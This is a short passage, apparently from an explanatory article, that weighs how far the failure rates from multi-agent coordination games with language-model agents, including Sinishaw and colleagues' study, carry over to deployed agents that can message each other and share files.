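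The failure rates in these games probably don't apply directly to deployed systems. Most of the experiments prevented agents from talking or seeing one another's actions, whereas deployed agents can often exchange messages, read shared files and follow assigned roles. Many of the models were also well behind today's best, and the strongest ones in Sinishaw and colleagues' study played only in pairs. But deployed agents may have long private histories, different tools and different software versions, which make them harder to predict than copies given the same short instructions.
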